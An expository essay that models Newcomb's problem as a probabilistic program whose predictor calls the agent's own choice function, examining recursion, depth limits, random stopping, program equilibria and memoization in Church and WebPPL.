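# Newcomb's problem as a probabilistic program in which the predictor runs the agent's own choice function

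## Newcomb's problem and agents that choose by inference

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure of the outcome. Before the agent chooses whether to take one box or two, a predictor forecasts the choice and puts a million dollars in one particular box only if it expects the agent to take that box alone. Philosophers have disagreed about the right choice since 1969, and each side has an argument that looks sound on its own.

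The agent can also be a computer program that simulates the possible consequences of its actions and chooses an action by probabilistic inference. The predictor can then be code that calls the agent's own choice function. But the agent has to simulate the predictor in order to choose, so the program calls itself endlessly. Programmers can stop this recursion in several ways. Some of the resulting programs take one box and others take two, and they often differ by only a line or so of code.

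### The boxes and the two arguments

In Newcomb's problem, a transparent box holds $1,000 and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take either the opaque box alone (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). A predictor with a good record has already forecast the choice. The opaque box holds the million if the predictor expected one-boxing and is empty if it expected two-boxing. The agent knows all of this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, the physicist William Newcomb formulated the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick presented it in 1969 as a case where two standard principles of choice conflict.

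In units of $1,000, the payoffs are:

| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | 1000 | 0 |
| Two-boxing | 1001 | 1 |

The dominance argument favours taking both boxes. The predictor has finished its work, so the opaque box is already full or empty. In either case, two-boxing pays 1 more than one-boxing.

The expected-utility argument favours one-boxing. The opaque box is very probably full given that the agent one-boxes, and very probably empty given that the agent two-boxes. Weighting the payoffs by these probabilities gives one-boxing a much higher expected utility.

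With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, whichever way the agent chooses, the averages are:

```
one-boxing:  0.99 × 1000 + 0.01 × 0  =  990
two-boxing:  0.01 × 1001 + 0.99 × 1  =   11
```

Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, do the same calculation for a 90% accurate predictor and get an average of $900,000 for taking one box and $101,000 for taking both. The two averages are equal at an accuracy of 50.05%, so the argument works for any predictor noticeably better than a coin toss.

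The dominance argument also has a version with averages in it. Let q be the probability that the opaque box is full, and use the same q for both actions, on the grounds that nothing the agent does now can change the contents:

```
one-boxing:  1000 × q
two-boxing:  1000 × q + 1
```

The predictor's accuracy affects q but not the comparison, because the average for two-boxing is always 1 higher than the average for one-boxing. If the agent starts out thinking it is equally likely to take one box or two, then q is 0.5 with the 99% predictor, and the averages are 500 for one-boxing and 501 for two-boxing. If the agent is nearly certain that it will one-box, the averages are roughly 990 and 991.

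These calculations belong to different theories. Both theories rate an action A by summing, over the possible states of the world S, the probability of S if A times the utility of A and S together. They differ in what "the probability of S if A" means. In evidential decision theory it is the ordinary conditional probability, P(S and A) divided by P(A), so an action is rated by what to expect given that the agent takes it. In causal decision theory it reflects what the action would bring about. In 1972 Robert Stalnaker suggested using the probability of the conditional "if the agent were to do A, S would obtain", and Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed the idea in print in 1978. Brian Skyrms and David Lewis later reached the same recommendations in Newcomb's problem by a different method. They listed the possible arrangements of everything outside the agent's influence, rated the action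 within each, and averaged the ratings using fixed probabilities, as in the calculation with q above.

Causal theorists would forgo the 979 units because they hold that evidence for a good outcome is worth nothing unless it also helps to produce the outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a coin with an unknown bias, where heads on one toss is evidence of heads on the next but does not cause it. Schmidtz and Wright retell a case of Nozick's in which Joe's father is either Stu, who died of an inheritable disease, or Tom, who did not. The gene for the disease also inclines people towards academic work. Joe would prefer an academic career, but he realizes that choosing athletics would be a sign that Tom is his father. Nozick thought it would be wild to decide on that basis, since Joe's choice cannot change who his father is.

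One-boxers reply that people who take one box end up richer. Causal theorists tend to accept this and say that the problem rewards irrationality. Some also concede that an agent who expects to face the problem should cultivate a disposition to one-box, since the predictor will detect it, but they still hold that the act of one-boxing is irrational. The two sides disagree even when the predictor is infallible. One-boxers then see a choice between 1000 and 1, while causal theorists answer that the agent who got 1000 would still have done better by taking both boxes.

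Part of the dispute is about how to describe the states. Schmidtz and Wright point out that the columns can be labeled "predictor correct" and "predictor mistaken" instead of "full" and "empty". One-boxing then pays 1000 if the predictor is correct and 0 if it is mistaken, while two-boxing pays 1 if the predictor is correct and 1001 if it is mistaken. Neither action dominates any more, and putting 99% on "correct" again gives expected payoffs of 990 for one-boxing and 11 for two-boxing. They regard this table as misleading because it hides that the contents of the box don't depend on the choice. A programmer also has to choose between these descriptions, because the code can draw either the contents of the box or whether the prediction matches the action.

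Even "99% accurate" is less definite than it sounds. Schmidtz and Wright credit Isaac Levi with noticing, in 1975, that the natural reading of such a record may be that 99% of the people whom the predictor expects to one-box do so. That is the probability of the action given the prediction, and the calculation above needs the probability of the prediction given the action. The two can be far apart. Suppose the predictor forecasts one-boxing for only 1% of people, and 99% of its forecasts of each kind come true. The one-boxers whom it foresaw make up 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099 of the population, and the one-boxers whom it missed make up 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099 as well. A person who one-boxes then has only an even chance of finding the million. (The evidential case survives, 500 against about 1.1, but by a much smaller margin.)

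Schmidtz and Wright make the choice depend on what the agent knows about causes. They would take both boxes if they knew that their choice had no effect on what was in the opaque box, but only one if they couldn't rule out some influence. The story leaves room for that doubt because it doesn't explain how the predictor works. A program leaves much less room, because the programmer has to specify, in order, how the prediction is made and what depends on it.

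### Programs that toss coins

A probabilistic program is an ordinary program that makes random choices. *Probabilistic programs as a unifying language of thought*, by Goodman, Gerstenberg and Tenenbaum, models human reasoning with programs written in a language called Church. The basic random choice in Church is `flip`, which returns true 70% of the time when its argument is 0.7. Each run of a program is a sample. Over many runs, some results occur more often than others, so the program represents a probability distribution.

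Each call to `flip` is a new toss. If a program tosses a fair coin, stores the result as `x`, and compares `x` with itself, the two values always match, whereas the results of two separate tosses match half the time. Goodman and colleagues use a similar example to show that a language with random choices needs a rule about when the draw takes place, since drawing once and copying the result is a different program from copying the draw and running each copy.

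Now take a program with two fair coins:

```
first  = flip(0.5)
second = flip(0.5)
return first
```

Suppose someone learns that at least one of the coins came up heads (true) and wants to know the probability that the first one did. They can find it by conditioning, which Goodman and colleagues define as guess-and-check: run the program, check whether the run meets the condition, return the result if it does, and start again if it doesn't. The returned results follow the conditional distribution.

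Guess-and-check can be slow, and a program this small does not need sampling. Exact inference by enumeration lists every possible run with its probability. This program has four possible runs (heads-heads, heads-tails, tails-heads, tails-tails), each with probability 1/4. The condition removes tails-tails. The first coin is heads in two of the remaining three runs, so the answer is 2/3.

Discarding a run multiplies its probability by zero, but a program can use other multipliers too. If the evidence is weaker, such as a rumour that makes tails-tails half as credible as before, the four runs have relative weights 1, 1, 1 and 1/2. The first coin is heads in runs with a total weight of 2 out of 3.5, so the probability of heads drops to 4/7, or about 0.57. In WebPPL, a later language based on JavaScript, `factor(x)` multiplies the weight of the current run by exp(x), so x is the logarithm of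 the multiplier. Only relative weights matter, because the inference rescales them at the end to sum to one.

### Sally and the vending machine

So far the conditions have been things that somebody observed. An agent written as an inference conditions on something that hasn't happened yet, namely success. The Church tutorial chapter *Inference about inference* has a small example. Sally stands at a vending machine with two buttons and wants a cookie. In plain notation, her choice function is:

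```
choose():
    action  = a or b, with probability 1/2 each
    outcome = machine(action)
    keep this run only if outcome is a cookie
    return action
```

The first line draws an action at random from a prior, which represents Sally's tendencies before she thinks about cookies. The second line simulates what the machine would do. The third discards the simulations in which she gets no cookie. It is as though Sally imagined that she already had a cookie and inferred which button she had pressed.

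If button a always gives a bagel and button b always gives a cookie, every run that survives has b in it, and Sally always presses b. The tutorial then makes the machine unreliable. Button a gives a bagel 90% of the time and a cookie 10% of the time, and button b does the reverse. Enumeration gives four runs:

| Action | Outcome | Probability | Survives? |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | bagel | 0.45 | no |
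| a | cookie | 0.05 | yes |
| b | bagel | 0.05 | no |
| b | cookie | 0.45 | yes |

The surviving runs have a total probability of 0.5, and those in which Sally pressed b have a probability of 0.45, so she presses b with probability 0.45/0.5 = 0.9. This is slightly odd, since b is plainly the better button and a sensible person would press it every time. Sally presses the wrong button one time in ten because some of the runs in which she did so ended well by luck.

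The prior also affects Sally's choice. If she has a strong habit of pressing a, with probability 0.9, and everything else stays the same, the surviving runs have probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for a and 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for b, so she presses each button half the time. In general, this kind of agent picks an action with probability proportional to the action's prior probability times its chance of success.

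Pressing a vending machine's button causes the snack to drop, so evidential and causal decision theorists would give Sally the same advice. But conditioning keeps the runs in which the action and the good outcome occur together, whether or not the action caused the outcome. If the program contains a correlation that arises some other way, such as one between an action and an earlier prediction of it, conditioning will reflect that too.

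### Softmax choice

*Inference about inference* describes Sally's behaviour as "soft-max optimal". A softmax agent chooses each action with probability proportional to an exponential of its expected utility:

```
P(action) = exp(alpha × EU(action)) / sum over all actions of exp(alpha × EU(action))
```

EU is the expected utility, and alpha, the sharpness, sets how strongly differences in expected utility affect the choice. With alpha at zero the agent picks at random. As alpha grows, mistakes become rarer, and in the limit the agent always takes the best action. If the prior over actions isn't uniform, we multiply each exponential by the prior probability of its action. Sally with the uniform prior fits the formula if her utility is the logarithm of the chance of a cookie and alpha is 1, because exp(log 0.9) is 0.9 and exp(log 0.1) is 0.1.

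With two actions, softmax chooses the better one with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−alpha × gap)), where gap is the difference in expected utility. In Newcomb's problem with the 99% predictor, an agent that rates the actions evidentially sees a gap of 979, so it one-boxes more than 99.99% of the time even when alpha is only 0.01. An agent that rates them causally sees a gap of 1, so at the same alpha it two-boxes only about 50.25% of the time. That rises to 73% when alpha is 1 and 99.3% when alpha is 5. A softmax program that one-boxes nearly half the time may therefore still be implementing causal decision theory, but with a low alpha. These values of alpha assume utilities in thousands of dollars. For utilities in single dollars, the equivalent values are a thousand times smaller.

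### Two places to put the utility

Sally either achieves her goal or doesn't. For graded utilities, the programmer replaces the condition with a weight, in one of two natural ways.

The agent in *Analyzing Bayesian cognitive models* chooses between an Italian and a French restaurant, weighting each by its expected utility. The Italian one turns out bad with probability 0.2, good with 0.6 and spectacular with 0.2; the French one has probabilities of 0.05, 0.9 and 0.05. The utilities are −10 for bad, 6 for good and 8 for spectacular. The agent draws a restaurant, and the program computes its average utility, 3.2 for the Italian or 5.3 for the French, and only then applies `factor` to alpha times that average. With a uniform prior over the restaurants, this matches the softmax formula exactly, and with alpha at 1 the agent picks the French one with probability 0.89.

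The alternative is to weight each single run by its own utility. The program draws a restaurant, draws one evening there, and applies `factor` to alpha times the utility of that evening. The code is shorter, because it never has to compute an average. Written as formulas, the total weight that each action receives is:

```
weighting by expected utility:  prior(action) × exp(alpha × average utility)
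weighting each run:             prior(action) × average of exp(alpha × utility)
```

Sally's program weights run by run, because keeping only the runs with a cookie is the same as giving a cookie a utility of 0 and anything else a utility of minus infinity. The two ways of weighting give opposite answers in a version of Newcomb's problem.

### An inference inside an inference

The restaurant agent picks an action by inference. As a step in that inference, it runs a smaller, complete inference by enumeration to find the average utility of a restaurant. This is called nested inference. Church and WebPPL allow it because the operator that performs inference is an ordinary function, which a programmer can call anywhere, including inside another inference.

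Nesting also lets one program reason about another agent. In *Inference about inference*, an observer sees Sally press b and tries to work out whether her goal is a bagel or a cookie. The observer's program draws one of the two goals at random, runs Sally's choice function with that goal, and keeps the run only if the function returns b.

In one version, button b is broken and gives a bagel or a cookie with equal probability, while a still gives a bagel 90% of the time. Pressing b is still evidence that Sally wants a cookie. If she wants a cookie, she presses b with probability 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1), about 0.83. If she wants a bagel, she presses b with probability 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.9), about 0.36, because a is much more likely to give her one. If the observer initially considered both goals equally likely, the probability that she wants a cookie is about 0.7 after she presses b. The evidence comes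 from her not choosing a, so the observer can use it only by running her whole choice, including the alternatives.

An observer who can run Sally's choice function to explain what she did can also run it beforehand to forecast what she will do, which is all a predictor needs. The forecast has no effect on the vending machine, but in Newcomb's problem it determines what is in the box, so the agent's simulation of the world has to include the predictor that is simulating the agent.

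## The predictor as a call to the agent: endless recursion and depth limits

### A choice function that calls itself

An agent like Sally can play Newcomb's problem if we replace her vending machine with the two boxes. The predictor takes only one line of code, a call to the agent's own choice function:

```
choose():
    action     = one-box or two-box, with probability 1/2 each
    prediction = choose()
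    million    = 1000 if prediction is one-box, otherwise 0
    thousand   = 1 if action is two-box, otherwise 0
    payoff     = million + thousand
    weight this run by exp(alpha × payoff)
    return action
```

Payoffs are in units of $1,000. Like Sally's choice function, `choose()` performs a complete inference over the lines below its name and returns an action from the resulting distribution. So the call on the second line is a nested inference, which should infer how the agent chooses and return one choice as the prediction.

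It never gets that far. Suppose someone starts the program, and the first call draws two-boxing as its candidate action. Before it can do anything else it needs a prediction, so it starts a second call. The second call draws a candidate of its own, say one-boxing, and then it needs a prediction too:

```
call 1:  action = two-box,  prediction = waiting for call 2
call 2:  action = one-box,  prediction = waiting for call 3
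call 3:  action = one-box,  prediction = waiting for call 4
...
```

Every run reaches the self-call whatever the coin tosses show, so no call gets as far as the line that fills the box. Guess-and-check and enumeration both fail because they need finished runs, and there are none. On a real computer, the program stops with an error when the memory for unfinished calls runs out. Moving the self-call elsewhere doesn't help, since the weight depends on the payoff and the payoff depends on the prediction.

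The problem can still have an answer even though the recursion never ends. A function defined as "call this function, halve the result and add one" also runs forever, but the equation x = x/2 + 1 has the solution x = 2. Evaluating the function from the top down never reaches that solution.

A search found no published version of this exact program, but all of its parts are published. Sally's choice function supplies the choice by inference, the restaurant agent supplies the weights, and the Church tutorial also has functions that call each other without end. In related work, Stuhlmüller's 2015 MIT thesis, *Modeling cognition with probabilistic programs*, uses programs to model nested reasoning in game theory, artificial intelligence and linguistics. He argues that this kind of reasoning needs the expressive power of probabilistic programs because they allow conditioning inside a model, whereas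 earlier formalisms could only condition a model from outside.

### The teacher and the learner

The endless pair in *Inference about inference* comes from a guessing game. A teacher takes a weighted die out of a bag and has to tell a learner which die it is, but may only do so by showing one of its sides. The teacher picks a side that would lead the learner to the right die. The learner picks a die for which the teacher would have shown that side:

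```
teacher(die):
    side = red, green or blue, with probability 1/3 each
    keep this run only if learner(side) is die
    return side

learner(side):
    die = A or B, with probability 1/2 each
    keep this run only if teacher(die) is side
    return die
```

Each function needs the other's result before it can check its condition, so neither ever returns. The only structural difference from `choose()` is that the loop passes through two functions instead of one.

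The tutorial breaks the loop with a depth argument, a number that goes down by one each time around. In the base case, when the number reaches zero, the learner stops reasoning about the teacher and assumes that the teacher rolled the die and showed whatever came up.

In the tutorial's example, die A lands on red, green and blue with probabilities 0, 0.2 and 0.8, and die B with probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The teacher shows green. A learner at depth 0 compares 0.2 with 0.3 and gives B a probability of 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. A learner at depth 1 assumes that the teacher expects a depth-0 learner. Such a teacher shows green with probability 0.41 when holding A and 0.30 when holding B, because a teacher holding B could also show red, which A never produces. The probability of B therefore falls to 0.30/0.71, or about 0.42. The tutorial credits the model to Shafto, Goodman and Frank, whose experiments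 found that people reason like the depth-1 learner when they believe that a helpful teacher picked the examples, but not otherwise.

So in this game one extra level of reasoning reverses the learner's best guess. The base case also has a natural meaning, because some learners do take examples at face value. Newcomb's problem has no obvious depth at which to stop the recursion.

### Agents that simulate their predictor

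The agent in `choose()` simulates the predictor, but only to find out what its candidate action would be worth. An agent could also simulate the predictor first and let the result decide what to do. Slimepriestess (2022), in *Breaking Newcomb's Problem with Non-Halting states*, describes an agent of this kind called Marion. If Marion predicts that the opaque box is full, she takes both boxes. If she predicts that it is empty, she takes only the opaque box, hoping that the predictor will have foreseen this and filled it. Without any randomness, her rule and the predictor's are:

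```
marion():
    return two-box if predictor() is full, otherwise one-box

predictor():
    return full if marion() is one-box, otherwise empty
```

Marion expects a full box and decides to take both, so the predictor leaves the box empty. She then decides to take one, so the predictor fills it, and the loop starts again. This loop is worse than the one in `choose()` because Marion's rule has no solution among definite choices. The function that halved its own result never finished either, but it did have a solution.

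Slimepriestess repairs the rule with a third clause, under which Marion takes only the opaque box if this reasoning never halts. The predictor can foresee that, so it fills the box and she gets 1000. One of the commenters who objected to this repair pointed out that no general method can tell an infinite loop from a very long one, because the halting problem is undecidable, and that a time limit only approximates the clause. The same commenter asked how Marion was supposed to find the best fallback, since choosing it seems to require having already solved the problem. This second objection seems right to me only in the narrow sense that the clause is an instruction to one-box, which Marion follows after her own reasoning has failed.

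Another commenter, Multicore, tried a version in which each side looks for a proof about the other instead of simulating it. Marion takes both boxes if she can prove that the opaque box is full, and otherwise takes only the opaque box. The predictor fills the opaque box if it can prove that she will take only that box, and otherwise leaves it empty. Multicore tentatively concluded that neither side would find a proof. Marion would then take only the opaque box and find it empty, her worst possible outcome.

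The loop disappears if the predictor is a program that stops on its own. An agent with enough computing time can then run the predictor to the end and learn what is in the box before choosing. LessWrong's *Agent Simulates Predictor* collects forum posts on this kind of case. Against such a predictor, Marion's original rule always makes the prediction wrong, because she takes both boxes when it forecast one-boxing and one box when it forecast two-boxing. She does no better than if she always took both boxes, since she gets the same 1001 when the box is full and 0 instead of 1 when it is empty. But an agent that looks and then always takes both boxes can also do badly. The predictor may be too slow to simulate this agent but still able to work out, by a shorter argument, that it always takes both. The predictor then leaves the box empty, so the agent misses out on the million because of its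 extra computing power.

### A depth limit and a fair coin

The tutorial's remedy for the teacher and learner also works for `choose()`. The function gets a depth argument, and at depth 0 it tosses a fair coin:

```
choose(depth):
    if depth is 0: return one-box or two-box, with probability 1/2 each
    action     = one-box or two-box, with probability 1/2 each
    prediction = choose(depth − 1)
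    million    = 1000 if prediction is one-box, otherwise 0
    thousand   = 1 if action is two-box, otherwise 0
    payoff     = million + thousand
    weight this run by exp(alpha × payoff)
    return action
```

Now `choose(2)` calls `choose(1)`, which calls `choose(0)`, which tosses a coin and returns the result. The depth-1 inference uses that result as its prediction and returns an action, which the depth-2 inference uses as its prediction.

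The program always ends, but exact enumeration can make it slow. The depth-2 inference has to consider both candidate actions, and it runs the whole depth-1 inference again for each. The number of calls roughly doubles with every level, and at depth 20 it is 2,097,151. Putting the prediction line above the action line brings this down to 21, because the inference then computes the prediction once and uses it for both candidates. The order of the two lines has no effect on the answer, since neither draw depends on the other. (Storing the results of earlier calls would save the same work.)

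In an undated email to a decision theory mailing list, Sennesh describes a Church prototype with a similar depth limit, for a game between two agents with two moves each. At level 0 an agent plays naively, at level 1 it observes its opponent's naive play, and at level 2 it observes its opponent observing its own naive play. Sennesh stops there, arguing that a game with two moves has only two levels of such reasoning. For `choose()`, going deeper is even less useful, because the answer stops changing at depth 1.

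### Why the program takes both boxes

Let p be the probability that `choose(depth − 1)` returns one-boxing. It is also the probability that the opaque box is full, and it is the same for both candidate actions, because the program draws the action and the prediction separately. Each candidate then collects this much weight:

```
one-boxing:  1/2 × (p × exp(1000 × alpha) + (1 − p))
two-boxing:  1/2 × (p × exp(1001 × alpha) + (1 − p) × exp(alpha))
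```

The second line is exactly exp(alpha) times the first, whatever p is. So when the inference rescales the weights to sum to one, p cancels:

```
P(one-boxing) = 1 / (1 + exp(alpha))
```

This is 0.269 when alpha is 1 and 0.0067 when alpha is 5, at every depth from 1 on and with any base case. If the agent at depth 0 always took one box, the agent at depth 1 would find a full box every time and would still prefer to take both. The program has to compute the prediction before it can choose, even though the prediction has no effect on its choice.

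The formula is the softmax choice of an agent for which the two actions' payoffs differ by 1, as in the causal calculation. Weighting by expected utility gives the same result, because the average payoffs also differ by 1 whatever p is.

The two ways of weighting agree because the payoff is the sum of one part that depends only on the prediction and another that depends only on the action. The exponential turns this sum into a product, so the action's part factors out. The two weightings give different results if the payoff isn't such a sum. Suppose that the visible box paid its 1 only when the opaque box was empty. With p at 0.5 and alpha at 1, two-boxing would have 0.5 more expected utility than one-boxing, and an agent that weighted by expected utility would one-box with probability 0.38. An agent that weighted each run would one-box about half the time, because the runs with a full box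 would have almost all the weight, and in those runs the two actions would pay the same.

Those runs dominate the original program as well. When alpha is 1, a run with a full box has exp(1000) times the weight of a run with the same action and an empty box, so nearly all the weight lies on runs with a full box. Like Sally with her cookie, the agent in `choose(depth)` imagines that it already has the million, but it can't infer much about its own action from this, since full boxes occur equally often with either candidate action.

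Running the agent's own code does not link the prediction to the action. The predictor can use the code to compute the probability of each choice, but not which choice the agent will make on a particular run. One toss of a coin is evidence about the next only if the coin's bias is unknown. Here the nested inference already computes the bias exactly, so another toss adds no information about it.

Sennesh ran into the same difficulty. The agents in Sennesh's prototype simulate each other, but they cooperate only when the prototype explicitly conditions on their making the same move. In the email, Sennesh hopes for a more general method that would discover this sameness automatically.

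### The predictor runs a shallower agent

The depth limit makes the program stop, but it also changes the problem. At depth k the predictor runs an agent of depth k − 1, which is a slightly different agent from the one whose choice it is forecasting. This matters most at depth 1, where the predictor is a coin toss and can't be right more than half the time. From depth 2 on, the shallower agent has the same odds as the deeper one, and the predictor does better:

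| Alpha | Depth | Chance of one-boxing | Chance that the box is full | Chance that prediction and action match | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.269 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 500.7 |
| 1 | 2 or more | 0.269 | 0.269 | 0.61 | 269.7 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.0067 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 501.0 |
| 5 | 2 or more | 0.0067 | 0.0067 | 0.987 | 7.7 |

If the agent one-boxes with probability q, the prediction matches its choice with probability q² + (1 − q)² from depth 2 on. At alpha 5 this is 98.7%, which resembles the predictor's accuracy in the original story. The agent does worse against this predictor than against one that tosses a coin, because this predictor correctly predicts that the agent will take both boxes.

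The record is less impressive for one-boxers. The predictor is right so often because the agent nearly always two-boxes and the predictor nearly always forecasts two-boxing. On the rare occasions when the agent takes only the opaque box, the prediction is still an independent draw, and the box is full with probability 0.0067. So the predictor is right about 99.3% of two-boxers and 0.7% of one-boxers. (Levi's worry about what "99% accurate" means applies here in an extreme form.)

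For this reason, an evidential decision theorist who read the code would also take both boxes. At alpha 5, the average payoff is 6.7 given one-boxing and 7.7 given two-boxing. With a predictor that was right 98.7% of the time about each action, the averages would be about 987 and 14. The program two-boxes, but this doesn't settle the dispute between evidential and causal decision theory, because both recommend two-boxing when the draws are independent.

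### Stopping at random

A random choice can also stop the recursion, without a depth argument. In *Inference about inference*, a speaker function and a listener function also call each other endlessly. The speaker chooses words so that the listener will understand, and the listener works out what such a speaker must have meant. The tutorial stops the recursion by having the listener take the sentence literally with some fixed probability, and otherwise reason about the speaker. That probability controls the average depth of the recursion.

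In Newcomb's problem, the same device changes the prediction line:

```
prediction = a fair coin toss if flip(epsilon), otherwise choose()
```

Here epsilon is the stopping probability. The function no longer needs a depth argument, so the predictor calls the same function with the same arguments, and the agent inside the predictor is no shallower than the one outside. But the prediction is sometimes a coin toss, so with alpha at 5 and epsilon at 0.1, prediction and action match 93.8% of the time instead of 98.7%. The agent's choice probability stays at 1/(1 + exp(alpha)), because the cancellation holds for any prediction drawn independently of the action.

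How many calls does this take? Suppose first that each call runs its lines only once. Let E be the expected total number of calls, including the first. With probability 1 − epsilon the first call starts another, which needs E calls in its turn:

```
E = 1 + (1 − epsilon) × E
E = 1 / epsilon
```

A stopping probability of 0.1 gives 10 calls on average, and 0.01 gives 100. The chain can be any length, but it ends with probability 1.

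Guess-and-check takes more computation because it may have to run the lines several times before it keeps a run, and each attempt needs a new prediction. One way for it to use weights is to keep a run with probability equal to its weight divided by the largest possible weight, which here is exp(1001 × alpha). It then almost never keeps a run with an empty box. With alpha at 1 and epsilon at 0.5, a call needs about 3.8 attempts on average, and half of these call `choose()` again. Each call therefore leads to about 1.9 further calls on average, so the expected total number of calls is infinite. With alpha at 1, the expected total is finite only if epsilon is above about 0.70.

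Exact enumeration never finishes for any epsilon below 1. It follows both results of `flip(epsilon)`. One leads to a coin toss and the other to a new call, which must finish its own enumeration before the first call can continue. The new call also follows both results, so some branch always remains open. A programmer could cut off the open branch once its probability was small enough, but that is a depth limit again, and with epsilon at 0.1 it takes 44 levels to bring the probability below 1%.

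### Grounded programs

Game theorists use random stopping in programs that simulate each other. In a program game, each player submits a program that plays for them and can read the other players' programs. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) builds on a program that Caspar Oesterheld proposed in 2019 for games such as the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

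Oesterheld's program, εGroundedFairBot, cooperates outright with probability epsilon. Otherwise it simulates the other program and copies its action. When two such programs meet, each simulation may start another, but eventually one of them cooperates outright. Every program further up the chain copies that cooperation, so both players cooperate.

Simulation with random stopping therefore leads to cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma but to two-boxing in `choose()`, because the two programs use the simulation's result differently. Oesterheld's program copies the result, so its base case determines the outcome. If the program defected outright with probability epsilon instead of cooperating, two copies of it would always defect. `choose()` treats the result as the contents of a box and takes the extra 1 as well, so the base case doesn't affect its choice.

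The method has trouble with more than one simulation per run. In a game with three players, a program may want to simulate both of the others. The same can happen in Newcomb's problem, for instance if a cautious predictor runs the agent twice and fills the box only when both runs one-box. If each call makes two further calls with probability 1 − epsilon, and again runs its lines only once, the expected total is:

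```
E = 1 + 2 × (1 − epsilon) × E
E = 1 / (2 × epsilon − 1)
```

The expected number of calls is finite only if epsilon is greater than one half. The program makes 5 calls on average when epsilon is 0.6, and 50 when it is 0.51.

When epsilon is below one half, the program may also run forever, which an infinite expected number of calls doesn't by itself imply. Cooper and colleagues show this by following the probability that the simulations go no deeper than a given level. Each call halts if it stops at once or if both of its simulations halt, so the halting probability h satisfies h = epsilon + (1 − epsilon) × h². When epsilon is below one half, the smaller solution is epsilon/(1 − epsilon), and h can't exceed it. The program halts two times in three when epsilon is 0.4, but only one time in nine when epsilon is 0.1. Reducing epsilon makes a prediction less likely to be a coin toss, but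 it also makes the program less likely to produce a prediction at all.

Cooper and colleagues avoid this by making the simulations stop together. In one version of their programs, all players share a sequence of random numbers. Each program counts how many numbers come before the first one below epsilon, and uses the count as its time step. At time step 0 it acts at once. At a later time step it simulates all the programs, including itself, but removes some numbers from the start of the sequence it passes to them, which puts them at earlier time steps. The sequence at the top level therefore fixes the depth of the whole tree. They prove that these programs halt against each other with probability 1, for any number of players and any epsilon above zero. A simulated program has no information about whether it is being simulated or how many levels lie above it.

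Programs that halt with probability 1 can still have an infinite expected running time. The number of simulations grows at each level by a factor of at least the number of players. With two players and the same stopping probability epsilon, a tree of depth t has probability epsilon × (1 − epsilon)^t and requires at least 2^t simulations, so if epsilon is below one half, the number of simulations grows faster with depth than the probability shrinks. Cooper and colleagues prove that if at least two of the programs have a stopping probability below one half, every program whose stopping probability is below 1 has an infinite expected running time against the others.

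Most of these simulations are duplicates, because each time step has only as many distinct simulations as there are players. If the programs store and reuse each result, the expected running time becomes finite. It is polynomial in 1/epsilon, where epsilon is the smallest value used by any of the programs, provided each program can compute its action from the simulated history in polynomial time.

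## Two kinds of memoization and what each changes

Memoization stores the result of a function call and reuses it when the same call comes up again. With a deterministic function, this only saves time. With a function that makes random choices, the programmer has to decide what to store. Distribution caching stores the distribution that the first call computed, and each later call draws a new value from it. Stochastic memoization stores the value that the first call drew, and each later call returns that value.

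Distribution caching speeds up the depth-limited `choose()` without changing its choice. Stochastic memoization can make the predictor infallible, and in one arrangement it makes the agent take one box.

### What Church and WebPPL store

Church has a function for stochastic memoization called `mem`. Goodman, Mansinghka and colleagues (2012), in *Church*, illustrate it with a fair coin. Two calls to `flip` agree half the time, but two calls to a memoized `flip` always agree. `mem` keeps one value for each argument, so a memoized function that draws a person's eye colour always returns the same colour for that person, but can return different colours for different people. In the formal definition, the program draws a value for every possible argument when it creates the memoized function, and later calls only look the values up. There may be infinitely many arguments, so a real implementation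 delays each draw until a call needs it, as the Haskell library LazyPPL does.

WebPPL has `mem` too, as well as a function called `cache`. According to WebPPL's documentation, values stored by `mem` last for one run of the program, while values stored by `cache` carry over to all runs. During an inference, a memoized coin can therefore land heads in one run and tails in another, whereas a cached coin would keep the same result across runs, and the inference would treat one random outcome as certain. The developers intend `cache` for deterministic functions.

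A choice function can still use `cache`, because choosing has two steps:

```
choice_distribution(depth):
    run the inference and return the distribution over actions

choose(depth):
    return one draw from choice_distribution(depth)
```

With exact enumeration, `choice_distribution` always returns the same distribution for the same depth, so it is safe to cache. Applying `mem` to `choose`, by contrast, fixes the action itself.

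The difference matters for the cautious predictor, which fills the box only if two runs of the agent both one-box. At alpha 1, the depth-limited agent one-boxes with probability 0.269. With distribution caching, the two runs are independent, so the predictor fills the box with probability 0.269², or about 0.072. With stochastic memoization, the second run always repeats the first, so the probability stays at 0.269.

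WebPPL's `mem` can also give wrong forecasts when one memoized predictor is used for several agents. It compares arguments by converting them to text, and all functions convert to the same text. If the predictor takes an agent's choice function as its argument, the second agent gets the first agent's forecast.

The Church paper also defines `DPmem`, which on each call randomly reuses an earlier value or draws a new one. With one value stored, it reuses that value with probability 1/(1 + a), where a is an adjustable parameter. When a is 0, `DPmem` behaves like `mem`, and as a grows it behaves more like a function with no memoization. With a fair coin and a at 0.02, two calls agree 99% of the time, which is about the predictor's accuracy in the original story.

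### Why neither kind stops the recursion

Memoizing the original `choose()`, without a depth limit, does not stop the endless recursion, even though the second call is identical to the first. The second call starts while the first is still waiting for its prediction, so there is no stored result to reuse. The same is true of every later call, so no call ever finishes and the store stays empty. This happens whether the store is meant to hold distributions or drawn values.

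The same problem arises in programs without any randomness. According to the documentation for the memoization module in OCaml's `core` library, the module does not detect or prevent infinite loops, such as those caused by a recursive call that repeats an argument. In Church, `mem` isn't defined for the original `choose()`, because Goodman and colleagues define it only for procedures that halt with probability 1. They also note that a recursive memoized function may not halt.

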